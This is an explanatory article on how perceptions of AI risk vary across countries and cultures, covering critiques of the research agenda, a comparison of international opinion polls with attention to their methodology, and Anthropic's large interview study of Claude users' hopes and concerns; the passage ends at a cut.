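# Cultural differences in how AI risks are perceived and researched

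## What are the claims about culture, AI risk and research?

People in some countries worry much more about artificial intelligence (AI) than people in others, and the dangers they have in mind also differ. Much of the research on those dangers comes from the United States. Some writers connect these two observations and argue that the particular background of the people who study AI risk steers the field towards some problems and away from others.

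The argument is a chain of three claims:

1. Cultural background shapes which dangers people notice.
2. The dangers that researchers and their funders notice shape what researchers study.
3. What researchers study decides which problems get attention.

If all three claims are true, a field whose members resemble one another will unintentionally miss dangers that people elsewhere would have spotted. But someone can accept one claim without accepting the others. For example, they might agree that culture influences what people fear but doubt that it has much effect on what researchers propose to study.

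*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), by three computer scientists who work on AI safety, argues that a government that waits for AI researchers' evidence before it acts will neglect some risks. The problems scientists work on are "not randomly selected", and White and Asian, English-speaking men, most of them far richer than the average person, dominate AI research. The paper's main example is fairness in India, where caste, religion and 22 official languages divide people along lines that a Western discussion of race and gender does not cover.

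Critics of the field reach a similar conclusion. In *A new writing series*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Okolo (2025) writes that the dominant discussion of AI safety has a Western framework and often puts abstract future scenarios ahead of harms that marginalised communities already suffer. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, go further and argue that the field's definition of safety determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Casper and colleagues and Okolo rely mostly on other people's findings. Silva and Oduro count papers, which can show what a field publishes but not why.

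### An illustration: face recognition

In this invented example, a city's police force buys software that matches faces from street cameras against a database of photographs.

If the police buy facial recognition software, an observer in Chicago who has read about mistaken arrests might ask whether it makes more errors on darker faces. An observer in Delhi might ask which neighbourhoods the police point the cameras at, and whether they are Muslim ones. An observer in Berlin might ask what law allows the police to keep the images. A researcher in any of these cities who mainly fears catastrophe might ignore the purchase, or ask whether tools like it could one day make a government impossible to remove.

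These questions lead to different research. The first needs a large set of test photographs with skin tone recorded, the second needs fieldwork with police and residents, and the third needs legal analysis. The answers can also conflict. If engineers even out the error rates, the system will track everybody equally well, and for the observer in Delhi that could be worse than what the police had before.

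Concerns about AI don't always divide along national lines. *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025) treats the surveillance of immigrants in the United States and of Muslim communities in India as two cases of the same problem. An undocumented worker in Texas may see surveillance cameras much as an observer in Delhi does, and quite differently from an engineer who lives nearby.

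### Whose views?

Discussions of culture and AI risk often fail to distinguish between three groups: the public, researchers, and the officials and funders who pay for research. Most of the survey evidence concerns the public, who have very little direct say in what researchers do. Researchers choose their questions day to day, but officials, foundations and companies limit those choices through budgets, calls for proposals and prizes. So if a survey found that Indonesians were relaxed about AI, it would not settle what Indonesian computer scientists think, and it would be even weaker evidence about the ministry that funds them.

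A research agenda, written down or not, is the set of questions that a field funds, publishes on and rewards. Silva and Oduro argue that the leading AI developers, government safety institutes and research nonprofits now set much of this agenda, because they decide which risks get a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) and which failures require action. If so, the backgrounds and interests of a few hundred people in those organisations may matter more than the average opinion in any country.

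### Risk perception and culture

Risk perception is people's judgement of how likely and how bad a danger is. The *Encyclopedia of Public Health* (2008), under *Risk Perception*, calls this judgement subjective. A population can worry a lot about a small risk or very little about a large one, so a high level of worry in a survey does not prove that AI is more dangerous in that country. The international standard for risk vocabulary, reproduced under *Risk perception* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, adds that a person's view of a risk reflects needs, issues, knowledge, belief and values. Only belief and values are plainly cultural. A translator's fear for her income reflects a need, for example, and someone who has never used a chatbot lacks knowledge.

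Culture means the values, beliefs and habits that a group shares. The group may be a nation, a religion, a profession or a political movement. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) asked 5,629 people in 13 countries to pick the three identities that mattered most to their culture from a list of 19. Religion or tradition was picked by 48%, family by 39% and nationality by 36%. The figures are rough because the Cameroonian sample had 56 people and the weighting makes populous countries count for more. Still, a study that compares two countries and calls the difference "cultural" has measured differences by nationality, which most of these respondents did not choose.

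Professions and movements also pass on habits of thought. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as a community with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge, and trace how it spreads its ideas through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. This complicates the first claim in the chain, because if a researcher in Bangalore and another in Berkeley learned which risks to worry about from the same forums, recruiting from more countries would change the field's questions less than one might hope.

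### AI safety, AI ethics and catastrophic risk

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, often focused on future, more capable systems. AI ethics is research on fairness, rights, accountability and power in the use of AI, often focused on systems already in use. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, including the loss of human control over AI and human extinction.

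People in the field disagree about what AI safety covers. The simplest account, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe it, includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include most of AI ethics. But they note that many safety researchers and organisations describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. Okolo defines AI safety broadly, including both biased algorithms and threats to humanity's existence. Silva and Oduro deliberately use a narrow definition because it matches the frameworks in which leading developers set out when a risk requires them to act.

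The choice of definition affects any charge of neglect. A narrow definition of AI safety largely excludes racial discrimination from the start, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge, so they add other measures. AI ethics, however, has studied discrimination for years. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics papers dealt largely with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers focused on anticipating risks from capabilities that AI systems might develop. Concerns common to both fields included opaque systems, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance. A language model classified about 95% of the papers as not engaging at all with the tensions between the two fields.

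*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, found safety research on a wide range of risks across the whole life of an AI system, and it disputes equating the field with existential risk. The criticism that AI safety ignores present harms may be true of developers' frameworks but not of peer-reviewed research.

### WEIRD samples

Much of this debate uses a term from psychology, "WEIRD", which Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced in *The Weirdest People in the World?* for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They objected that psychologists commonly ran experiments on whoever was at hand, usually American undergraduates, and published the results as facts about human beings. They cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, which found that 68% of subjects came from the United States and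 96% from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. About 73% of first authors worked at American universities.

A narrow sample is a problem if people differ across populations. To check whether they do, Henrich and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared populations on subjects from visual illusions to fairness and moral reasoning, and found that WEIRD people were frequently outliers.

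Writers on AI who cite this work tend to overlook two of its limits. First, Henrich and colleagues took no position on what causes the differences. They thought many were probably cultural but left room for environment and genes. Second, they criticized the samples psychologists use. A psychologist who tests only Americans may get the wrong answer about humanity, but that does not show she asked the wrong question. The argument about AI risk also requires that unrepresentative researchers ask unrepresentative questions, and the WEIRD literature does not show this.

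### What "US-centred" can mean

The phrase covers at least five things, and a project can be US-centred in one way without being so in the others.

In the plainest sense, the claim is that the universities, companies and institutes that do the research are in the United States. Analysts usually measure this by the addresses on papers, but a professor at an American university may have grown up in Lagos, so addresses don't show where researchers come from.

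AI research done outside the United States can still depend on American money. Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners in AI ethics and policy, based in countries from Ghana to Ecuador. Many felt pressure to describe their work as about the "Global South", a label they disliked, to get the attention of US-oriented publishers and funders. The same brief points to Meta's funding of AI ethics research in Africa, India, Asia Pacific and Latin America, and warns that such work can end up serving the company's products ahead of local needs. The interviews show one way that American funding can influence research elsewhere, but 20 interviews cannot show how common this is.

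Okolo notes that the prominent language models are built around English, which reinforces the predominance of tests in English. A failure that appears only in Amharic, for example, will not show up in those tests.

Research data can come disproportionately from the United States wherever the researchers work. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined 128 papers with identifiable human participants from FAccT, a leading conference on the fairness of AI systems. All the participants were from Western countries in 84% of the papers, and all were from the United States in 63%. This is partly because researchers reuse the same few public datasets, several of which contain American records. Participants in FAccT papers were also more Western than those in papers from a comparable conference on human-computer interaction, and Septiandri and colleagues found no evidence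 that the authors' countries of affiliation explained the difference.

Assumptions are the hardest to measure. Okolo's examples are TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE, two widely used tests of language models that favour knowledge of American law, politics and culture. Translating them into Hindi would not remove those assumptions. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study of image generators in South Asia, likewise argues that methods of evaluating fairness built on Western experience can overlook the grounds on which people discriminate elsewhere. *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats this as a general problem that can arise whenever the culture that shapes an AI system differs from its users' cultures.

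### What evidence would settle it?

To show that culture shapes which dangers people notice, researchers have to ask people in different cultures the same questions, in words that mean the same to all of them. They also have to rule out other explanations, such as differences in income, politics and experience with AI. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) starts in the right place by comparing how people in Germany and China judge the risks and benefits of AI and weigh one against the other. But Germany and China differ in many ways, and a comparison of only two countries cannot show which of those differences explains any gap in people's judgments.

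Open-ended studies also let people name risks that no questionnaire lists. *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a study by researchers in Saudi Arabia, compared an existing classification of the risks that generative AI poses to young people with social media posts and interviews. Three of the five broad categories that resulted were new, including religious and moral risk and the violation of cultural norms. Asking in a new place did turn up new risks, but it is less clear whether Saudi culture is the cause, because devout parents in Alabama might well name religious risk too if asked.

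Showing that cultural differences in which risks people notice also affect which risks get studied requires evidence about researchers and funders themselves. Ideally, a study would follow individual researchers and find that those from different backgrounds choose different topics even when they have similar training, employers and grants. A funder that changed its priorities would also provide a good natural experiment. Without such evidence, it is easy to mistake other causes for culture. Casper and colleagues list several: companies keep information to themselves, some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and the technology industry pays for much of the research. All of these would leave gaps in the research even if the field's members perfectly represented humanity.

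What a research community says it fears is also a poor guide to what its members publish at conferences. Silva and Oduro identified 2,182 AI safety papers at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist, deceptive AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, which are close to the worries that researchers give as the reason for the field. The count probably understates the effort. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that much safety research appears as preprints and blog posts, and concern about catastrophe may indirectly motivate a paper on how a model works inside.

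The last claim, that research determines which problems get attention, needs evidence that papers on a problem appear before regulators and companies become interested in it. Silva and Oduro argue for something closer to the reverse. They say developers' safety frameworks determine which tests people build, and the tests then shape which research can get funded and published. Causation could easily run in both directions.

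Finally, anyone who calls a problem neglected needs a standard for how much study it deserves. Counting papers can't establish that standard, because it depends on how bad the harm is, how many people it affects and whether more research would help.

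## How much more do some countries worry about AI than others?

Polls find that the share of people who worry about AI is two to three times as high in the most worried countries as in the least worried. Mostly the same countries rank highest and lowest from poll to poll, but the order in between depends heavily on how pollsters phrase the question and recruit respondents.

### The main surveys

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the samples that come closest to representing whole populations. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports its interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and with 5,023 Americans that June. China was not included. Interviewers telephoned people in most of the richer countries and met them face to face in ten others, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria.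 They asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The medians across countries were 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% mainly excited.

The polling company Ipsos asks people separately whether products and services using AI make them nervous and whether they make them excited, so respondents can agree with both statements or neither. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) summarises the latest edition of the company's AI Monitor, a survey of 23,532 online adults in 32 countries. Excitement and nervousness were almost equally common worldwide, with Asians and Latin Americans more often excited and Europeans and North Americans more often nervous. The previous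 edition (Ipsos, 2025) covers 30 countries and is easier to compare with Pew's survey because its fieldwork (21 March to 4 April 2025) took place in the same months.

*Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, published by the research firm GlobeScan in May 2026, covers only Gen Z, the generation now in its teens and twenties. It draws on an online survey from July and August 2025, in which GlobeScan asked 31,960 people of all ages in 33 markets how serious they thought various global problems were. In both India and the United States, 40% of Gen Z considered the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with 13% in China and 12% in Japan. If a quarter of the sample belongs to Gen Z, each national figure comes from about 240 people and could easily be six percentage points too high or too low.

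The British firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. *AI becomes a top global concern*, a June 2026 article by Zhang and Johnson, reports that opinion was on balance most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. It was most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

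Two more surveys measured acceptance of AI and trust in it. The public relations firm Edelman (2025) asked people in five countries whether they embraced or rejected the growing use of AI. In the United States 49% rejected it and 17% embraced it, with similar figures in Britain and Germany. In Brazil 24% rejected it and 35% embraced it, and in China 10% rejected it and 54% embraced it. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 53% of employees in that survey trusted AI for work purposes. The figure was between 40% and 48% in most North American and European countries, and far higher in India, China and Nigeria.

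The table sets the three surveys with the most comparable questions side by side. All the figures are percentages from 2025.

| Country | Mainly concerned (Poushter and colleagues) | Mainly excited (Poushter and colleagues) | Nervous (Ipsos) | Excited (Ipsos) | Gen Z: dangers "very serious" (GlobeScan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 10 | 64 | 38 | 40 |
| Italy | 50 | 12 | 44 | 49 | 13 |
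| Australia | 49 | 13 | 67 | 40 | 34 |
| Brazil | 48 | 10 | 46 | 57 | 23 |
| Canada | 45 | 9 | 64 | 31 | 27 |
| Britain | 39 | 13 | 61 | 37 | 30 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 14 | 43 | 80 | 39 |
| Germany | 29 | 17 | 46 | 45 | 24 |
| Japan | 28 | 16 | 29 | 46 | 12 |
| India | 19 | 16 | 65 | 65 | 40 |
| South Korea | 16 | 22 | 40 | 69 | 21 |

### Worry in English-speaking countries, excitement in Asia

Pollsters usually conclude from these numbers that people in English-speaking countries are worried about AI, while people in much of Asia are excited about it. In the 2025 Ipsos figures, Australia, Canada, the United States, Ireland and Britain are five of the six most nervous countries, and no more than 41% of people in any of them were excited. In contrast, 80% of Indonesians, 79% of Thais and 77% of Malaysians were excited. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* describes the same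 English-speaking group in the 2026 results. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling firm Morning Consult, also finds that distrust of AI brands is concentrated in rich English-speaking countries.

Pew's survey shows the same pattern for worry, though less clearly. The United States, Australia and Canada are among the six most concerned countries, but so are Italy, Brazil and Greece.

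Pew's survey gives much less support to the finding about excitement. Only 14% of Indonesians told Pew they were mainly excited, slightly fewer than in Germany. The highest figure in any country was 29%, in Israel. Some of the gap comes from the question, since a person can be excited about AI without being more excited than concerned. But a country where 80% of people are excited and 43% are nervous ought to have more than 14% who are mainly excited.

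Trust in regulation varies across countries in a similar pattern. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, the share of people who trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. Whether trust explains the differences in worry is discussed later, along with the roles of income, politics and culture.

National averages also hide large differences within countries. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of Greeks under 35. That 41-point gap is larger than the one between the United States and South Korea. Young Americans are unusual because they worry nearly as much as older Americans, so the United States stands out more in a survey of Gen Z than in a survey of all adults. Age differences may also explain why Italy is near the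 top of Pew's table and near the bottom of GlobeScan's.

### Change since 2022

Nervousness about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and has changed little since. In Stanford HAI's series from the Ipsos surveys, 39% of people worldwide said that AI products made them nervous in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The list of countries surveyed has changed from year to year, which could account for a point or two of the 13-point rise but hardly for all of it.

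The share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks also rose between 2022 and 2025, by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, so people did not become more negative overall. Perhaps many had no opinion of AI until they used it, and then developed hopes and fears together.

The Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows that younger Americans have become less excited and more worried.

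Changes in a single country over a single year deserve more suspicion. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness rose most sharply in India between 2024 and 2025, by 14 points. But the Ipsos figures for India were 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, so the rise since 2023 was only 7 points. In the United States, the figures for those years were 63%, 64% and 64%. The swing in India seems more likely to reflect some instability in the Indian samples than a real fall in nervousness one year and a larger rise the next.

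### India and Japan: the same balance, opposite ranks

In the 2026 AI Monitor, 63% of Indians said that AI products made them nervous, compared with 31% of Japanese. By that measure, India ranks among the most worried countries in the survey and Japan among the least. But Indians were also more likely to say that AI products made them excited, by 79% to 47%. If we subtract nervousness from excitement, both countries come out at +16 points, so by that measure they feel much the same about AI.

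The two Indian percentages add up to 142, so at least 42% of Indian respondents must have agreed with both statements, compared with at most 31% of Japanese respondents.

People who said that AI makes them excited and also that it makes them nervous may have been ambivalent. A call-centre worker in Pune who enjoys using a chatbot and expects it to take her job has good reason to say both. Ipsos interprets its worldwide results this way, writing that in many cases the same people feel both emotions. In its 2025 report, Ipsos called Japan "neither excited nor nervous", which on this reading means that many Japanese do not feel strongly either way.

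The other possibility is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Some people agree to be polite to an interviewer, and others to finish a questionnaire faster. The habit is more common in some countries than in others. Someone who agrees with everything will say yes to both "nervous" and "excited", so her answers will look the same as those of the worker in Pune.

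It is tempting to think that the subtraction takes care of this, because yes-saying inflates both numbers. It doesn't. Suppose that a share *y* of respondents agrees with everything, and that a share *t* of the others sincerely agrees with a given statement. The survey will then show

observed agreement = *y* + (1 − *y*) × *t*

Subtracting one statement from the other removes the first *y* but still leaves the sincere difference multiplied by (1 − *y*), which makes it look smaller than it is. If 30% of Indians agreed with everything and no Japanese did, the sincere Indian figures would be 47% nervous and 70% excited. India's true balance would be +23, and its match with Japan would be a coincidence.

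The 2025 Ipsos results suggest that acquiescence doesn't explain the whole difference in nervousness. That year, 65% of Indians and 29% of Japanese were nervous. If acquiescence alone explained this gap, about half of the Indian respondents would have to agree with everything while the rest answered like the Japanese. In the same survey, 66% of Japanese agreed that AI products should have to disclose that they use AI. By the same arithmetic, 83% of Indians should have agreed, but only 67% did, well below the 30-country average of 79%.

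Indonesia's results are also hard to reconcile with the view that Asian respondents agree out of politeness. In the same survey, 91% of Indonesians said they had a good understanding of AI and 91% wanted disclosure, but only 43% agreed that AI made them nervous, so they weren't simply agreeing with every statement.

Pew didn't ask respondents to agree or disagree with a statement, so its question should be a useful check. Of the Indians who answered it, about 26% were mainly concerned, 53% felt both equally and 22% were mainly excited. For Japan the figures were 28%, 56% and 16%, so the two countries again look nearly identical. But people could choose "equally concerned and excited" whether they had strong mixed feelings or hardly any feelings. Pew's figures therefore support the finding that the balance of concern and excitement is similar in both countries, but they don't show which country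 worries more intensely.

GlobeScan's question does measure how strongly people worry, and 40% of young Indians answered "very serious", compared with 12% of young Japanese. This suggests a real difference in worry but doesn't prove it, because countries also differ in how readily people choose the ends of a scale over the middle.

Two fairly inexpensive changes to the surveys could settle the matter. Ipsos could add the opposite statement, that AI products make people feel calm. The ambivalent worker in Pune would reject it, while a yes-sayer would accept it along with the other two. Pollsters could also split each national sample at random, giving one half the usual statement and the other a question with answers from "not at all nervous" to "very nervous". If India's lead over Japan were much smaller in the second half, acquiescence would account for much of that lead.

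### Brazil and India: two surveys that disagree

Brazil ranks fourth of 25 countries for concern about AI in Pew's survey, but joint 23rd of 30 for nervousness in the 2025 Ipsos survey. India ranks second from last for concern in Pew's survey, but second for nervousness in the Ipsos one. The surveys took place within a few months of each other, so a news event is unlikely to have caused these differences.

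The two surveys match poorly in general, not only for these two countries. Across the 21 countries that appear in both, the correlation between the share who are nervous and the share who are mainly concerned is only 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Using the balance of worry over excitement in both surveys raises the correlation to 0.47. An increase is expected, since Pew's question already asks people to weigh one feeling against the other, but 0.47 is still a weak basis for ranking countries.

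The difference in questions explains much of the puzzling results from India. In 2025, 65% of Indians said they were excited about AI and 65% said they were nervous, so many of them would tell Pew that they felt both equally.

This doesn't work for Brazil. In the Ipsos sample there, 57% were excited and 46% nervous, which should leave relatively few people mainly concerned, but Pew found 48% mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited.

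Differences in who answered are a better explanation. An online panel includes only people who are online and willing to fill in questionnaires, whereas Pew interviewed Brazilians in person, including many whom a panel would miss. Poushter and colleagues report that people with less education were more likely than others to be mainly concerned in about half of the countries Pew surveyed, as were people who used the internet less in many countries. The other surveys agree with Ipsos about Brazil. Public First found it among the most positive countries, and Edelman found that more Brazilians embraced AI than rejected it. Pew, the only one of the four that reports interviewing Brazilians face to face, was also the only one to find them so worried. Pew could test this explanation by publishing its Brazilian answers separately for people who are online almost constantly. If their answers resembled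 the Ipsos results, differences in who answered would explain most of the gap between the two surveys.

Pew's low figure for India has a different weakness. Only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, but 26% gave no answer. If all of them had been mainly concerned, India's figure would have been 45%, the same as Canada's. The true figure is surely well below that, but India ranks near the bottom partly because so many people gave no answer. Brazil's high ranking is much more reliable because only 5% gave no answer there.

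### Who answers online surveys

Indonesia shows how much an online sample can differ from a national one. Pew's interviewers found that 43% of Indonesian adults had heard or read nothing at all about AI. In the same spring, 91% of the Indonesians in the Ipsos survey said they had a good understanding of it. People overstate their knowledge, but it is hard to believe the two samples represent the same population.

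India's results may show how the survey method affects the answers. Agency Reporter printed the sample details of a 30-country survey whose countries and total match the 2025 AI Monitor. About 1,800 of the roughly 2,200 respondents in India answered face to face. For the 2026 edition, Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 people in India on its online platform, and it shows no trend for the country. Between the two editions, the share of Indians who were excited rose from 65% to 79%, while nervousness barely changed. In Japan, the excited share rose by one point. India's balance, which was +16 in 2026 and similar to Japan's, had been zero in 2025. Indians may have become more excited in a year, but the switch to a more connected group of respondents could have had the same effect. Ipsos's decision not to show a trend suggests some caution about comparing the two editions.

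The Melbourne and KPMG survey raises the same doubt. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of respondents intentionally used AI regularly. Among employees in India and Nigeria, more than 80% used it regularly at work. In Pew's survey, which covers all adults, 14% of Indians and 17% of Nigerians had heard a lot about AI. Stanford HAI points out that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated, and that other data show people in richer countries using AI more. The researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. This is only partly reassuring, because adjusting for education compares more and less educated Nigerians who are online and leaves out those who are offline.

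The bias in online surveys is probably small in Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, where most people are online. It is probably large in Indonesia, India, Nigeria and, to a lesser extent, Brazil. So these surveys tend to exaggerate enthusiasm in the same countries that commentators single out as enthusiastic.

### Wording, translation and measurement invariance

Small differences in wording can affect results even within one country and one language. In late March 2025, Pew asked Americans how much they trusted the United States to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 44% said a lot or some. At almost the same time, Ipsos asked Americans whether they trusted the government of the United States to regulate AI responsibly, and 31% agreed. The samples also differed, so wording may not be the only cause, but the 13-point gap is larger than the gap between many pairs of countries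 on these lists.

Translation adds to the problem. A Japanese translator has to choose among words for anxiety, tension and unease, none of which exactly matches the English "nervous", and "excited" is at least as hard to translate. A milder or stronger word would change Japan's rank even if Japanese people felt the same. The five English-speaking countries at the top of the Ipsos list may look a little more alike than they are because respondents there read the same words. Comparing English and French speakers in Canada within the same survey would be a good way to check this.

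Survey researchers call the condition that a question measures the same thing in every group "measurement invariance". A simple way to write it is

answer = *a* + *b* × worry + error

Here *a* is where people in a country start on the answer scale, and *b* is how much an extra unit of real worry changes their answer. If *b* is the same everywhere, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether older people worry more than younger people in both India and Japan. To compare national averages, they also need *a* to be the same. For a statement about nervousness, acquiescence and a translation that makes the statement easier to accept both raise *a*. A ten-point difference between two countries could therefore come from *a* alone.

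To test for invariance, researchers need to ask several questions about the same feeling in every country. They fit the equation to all of the questions together and check whether one set of values for *a* and *b* works everywhere. Most of the headline figures in the surveys above come from single questions, so they can't be tested this way. Anyone who ranks countries by these figures is assuming that the questions would pass, although nobody has shown that they fail.

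Research on public attitudes to AI is concentrated in a few countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025. The United States appears in 28.3% of them, Germany in 9.6%, the United Kingdom in 9.2%, China in 8.4%, Australia and Japan in 6.0% each, and India in 5.6%. Australia appears in slightly more studies than India, although its population is about 2% of India's. Only 10.4% of the studies compare several countries. The review used English search keywords, so it probably missed work in Chinese, Portuguese and other languages, and the true imbalance may be smaller. Even so, relatively few studies could explain why a questionnaire written for Americans gives odd results in Brazil or India.

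### Which differences survive these checks?

The safest finding is that Americans worry more about AI than South Koreans and Japanese do. The share of people who worry is 1.6 to 3.3 times as large in the United States, depending on the survey. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, cannot explain this difference. The difference also appears in Pew's question, which has no statement to agree with, and Americans who agree that AI makes them nervous readily deny that it excites them. Online samples can't explain it either, since Pew telephoned people in both Asian countries and almost everyone it reached gave an answer. People in Australia, Canada and Britain also worry more than South Koreans and Japanese in every survey in the table.

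Worry about AI is low in Japan, but so is excitement, which is below the international average in the 2025 Ipsos survey. South Korean excitement is well above that average, so the phrase "Asian optimism" about AI combines at least two different attitudes.

Americans are far more likely than Chinese people to reject the growing use of AI (49% versus 10%). GlobeScan found a similar contrast among young people using a different question. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, could not plausibly produce differences this large. But Pew did not survey China, so there is no comparable in-person or telephone survey to check these results against, and it is uncertain how freely people in China answer surveys.

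Differences between English-speaking countries and Europe are less well established. In Pew's survey, Germans, Swedes and the Dutch are less concerned than Americans, but Italians are just as concerned and Greeks almost as concerned. In Edelman's survey, Germans were almost as hostile to AI as Americans were.

The claim that people in poorer countries are generally more enthusiastic about AI rests mainly on online surveys. It may be true of educated people in Jakarta, Lagos and São Paulo. But the best available sample of Brazilians as a whole suggests the opposite, and so many Indians gave no answer that no one can be sure whether the claim is true of India as a whole.

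## Do people in different regions fear different things?

In nearly every region, people who describe their worries about AI in their own words most often mention the same three: AI gets things wrong, it takes people's jobs, and it leaves people without control over decisions. Most regional differences concern less common worries, and many are small. Regions differ much more when researchers ask about a specific use of AI, such as identifying pedestrians who break traffic rules.

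Earlier research often recorded only a general mood. Before ChatGPT came out, Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries about whether they found AI exciting, useful, worrying or futuristic. According to *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, worry dominated in the United States, Canada and Australia, and excitement in India, Brazil and Nigeria, while South Koreans emphasised usefulness. So the pattern in recent online surveys is older than ChatGPT. But these four categories don't show whether an Australian who calls AI worrying is thinking of, say, her job, her privacy or a robot uprising.

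### What Claude users said

Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, let people answer more freely. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about AI, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

The interviewer was a version of Claude. It asked everyone the same set questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. It began with hopes, asking people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had already taken a step in that direction. Then it asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against this vision or their values.

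Anthropic used Claude again to sort the transcripts, building classifiers that assign each one to categories. The classifiers gave each person one main hope but any number of concerns, so someone who feared for both her job and her privacy counts towards both totals. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% raised none. Worldwide, 27% mentioned unreliability, 22% jobs and the economy, and 22% the loss of human autonomy.

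Governance gaps, such as missing laws and unclear liability, came up in 19% of interviews in Oceania and 18% in North America, compared with 15% worldwide. Western Europeans mentioned surveillance and privacy unusually often (17%, compared with 13% worldwide). East Asians mentioned governance (12%) and surveillance (7%) less than people in any other region. They were more likely to mention a loss of meaning (13%) and cognitive atrophy (18%), which means losing skills or the habit of thinking by relying on AI.

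Anthropic concludes that people in the West worry about who owns and controls AI, while East Asians worry more about how using it affects them personally. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Western Europeans mentioned surveillance more than twice as often as East Asians did. But concern about cognitive atrophy was only about two percentage points more common in East Asia than worldwide, and concern about loss of meaning only about one. With about 10,000 East Asian interviews, the margin of sampling error is under one point. The two-point gap is therefore probably not due to chance, but it is a small difference on which to base a claim about a whole region.

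People in poorer regions more often had no concerns at all, with 18% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in both Central and South Asia, compared with 8% in North America and Oceania. This lowers the figures for every specific worry in those regions. For example, jobs and the economy came up in 18.2% of interviews in Sub-Saharan Africa and 24.6% in North America. Among people who had any concern, the shares would be about 22% and 27%, which narrows the gap by nearly a third.

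### How far can the interviews be trusted?

Everyone in the study already used Claude, and people who find AI frightening or useless are less likely to have an account. In a separate survey, Anthropic found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. The interviews therefore probably understate fear about jobs. They may also distort the comparison between regions, because Claude users are likely to be less typical of the population in Uganda than in Canada. About 23,000 of the interviews came from North America and about 2,000 from Sub-Saharan Africa.

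Asking about hopes first also meant that people in different regions were in effect answering somewhat different questions about their concerns, even though the wording was the same. The question about concerns referred back to each person's own vision, and these visions differed by region. More people in Africa, South Asia and Latin America wanted AI to help them start a business, while more North Americans wanted it to manage their daily lives. A woman in Kampala who has just described the shop she hopes to open will naturally think next of what could ruin it, such as wrong answers from a chatbot. She may be just as worried about fake videos at election time but have no reason to mention them.

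The results also depend on how the classifiers define each concern. Anthropic counted 27% of people as worried about unreliability based on what they said when asked about concerns, and 37% when it included complaints about unreliable AI anywhere in the interview. In a related analysis of the economic answers, Anthropic measured fear of job loss by having Claude find direct quotes in which people indicated that their own role was at risk, which would miss anyone who was worried but didn't say so. A stricter or looser definition should move the figures for all regions in the same direction and so have little effect on comparisons between them, assuming Claude interprets Korean as accurately as English.

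Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. It wrote the questions, used its own product to conduct the interviews, sorted the answers and decided what to publish, and the people interviewed were its customers. Some may have held back criticism out of politeness, though 12% complained that AI was too restricted and 11% that it was too agreeable. An independent team could check for bias by having human interviewers ask users and non-users in a few of the countries the same questions, starting with those about concerns.

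### Jobs

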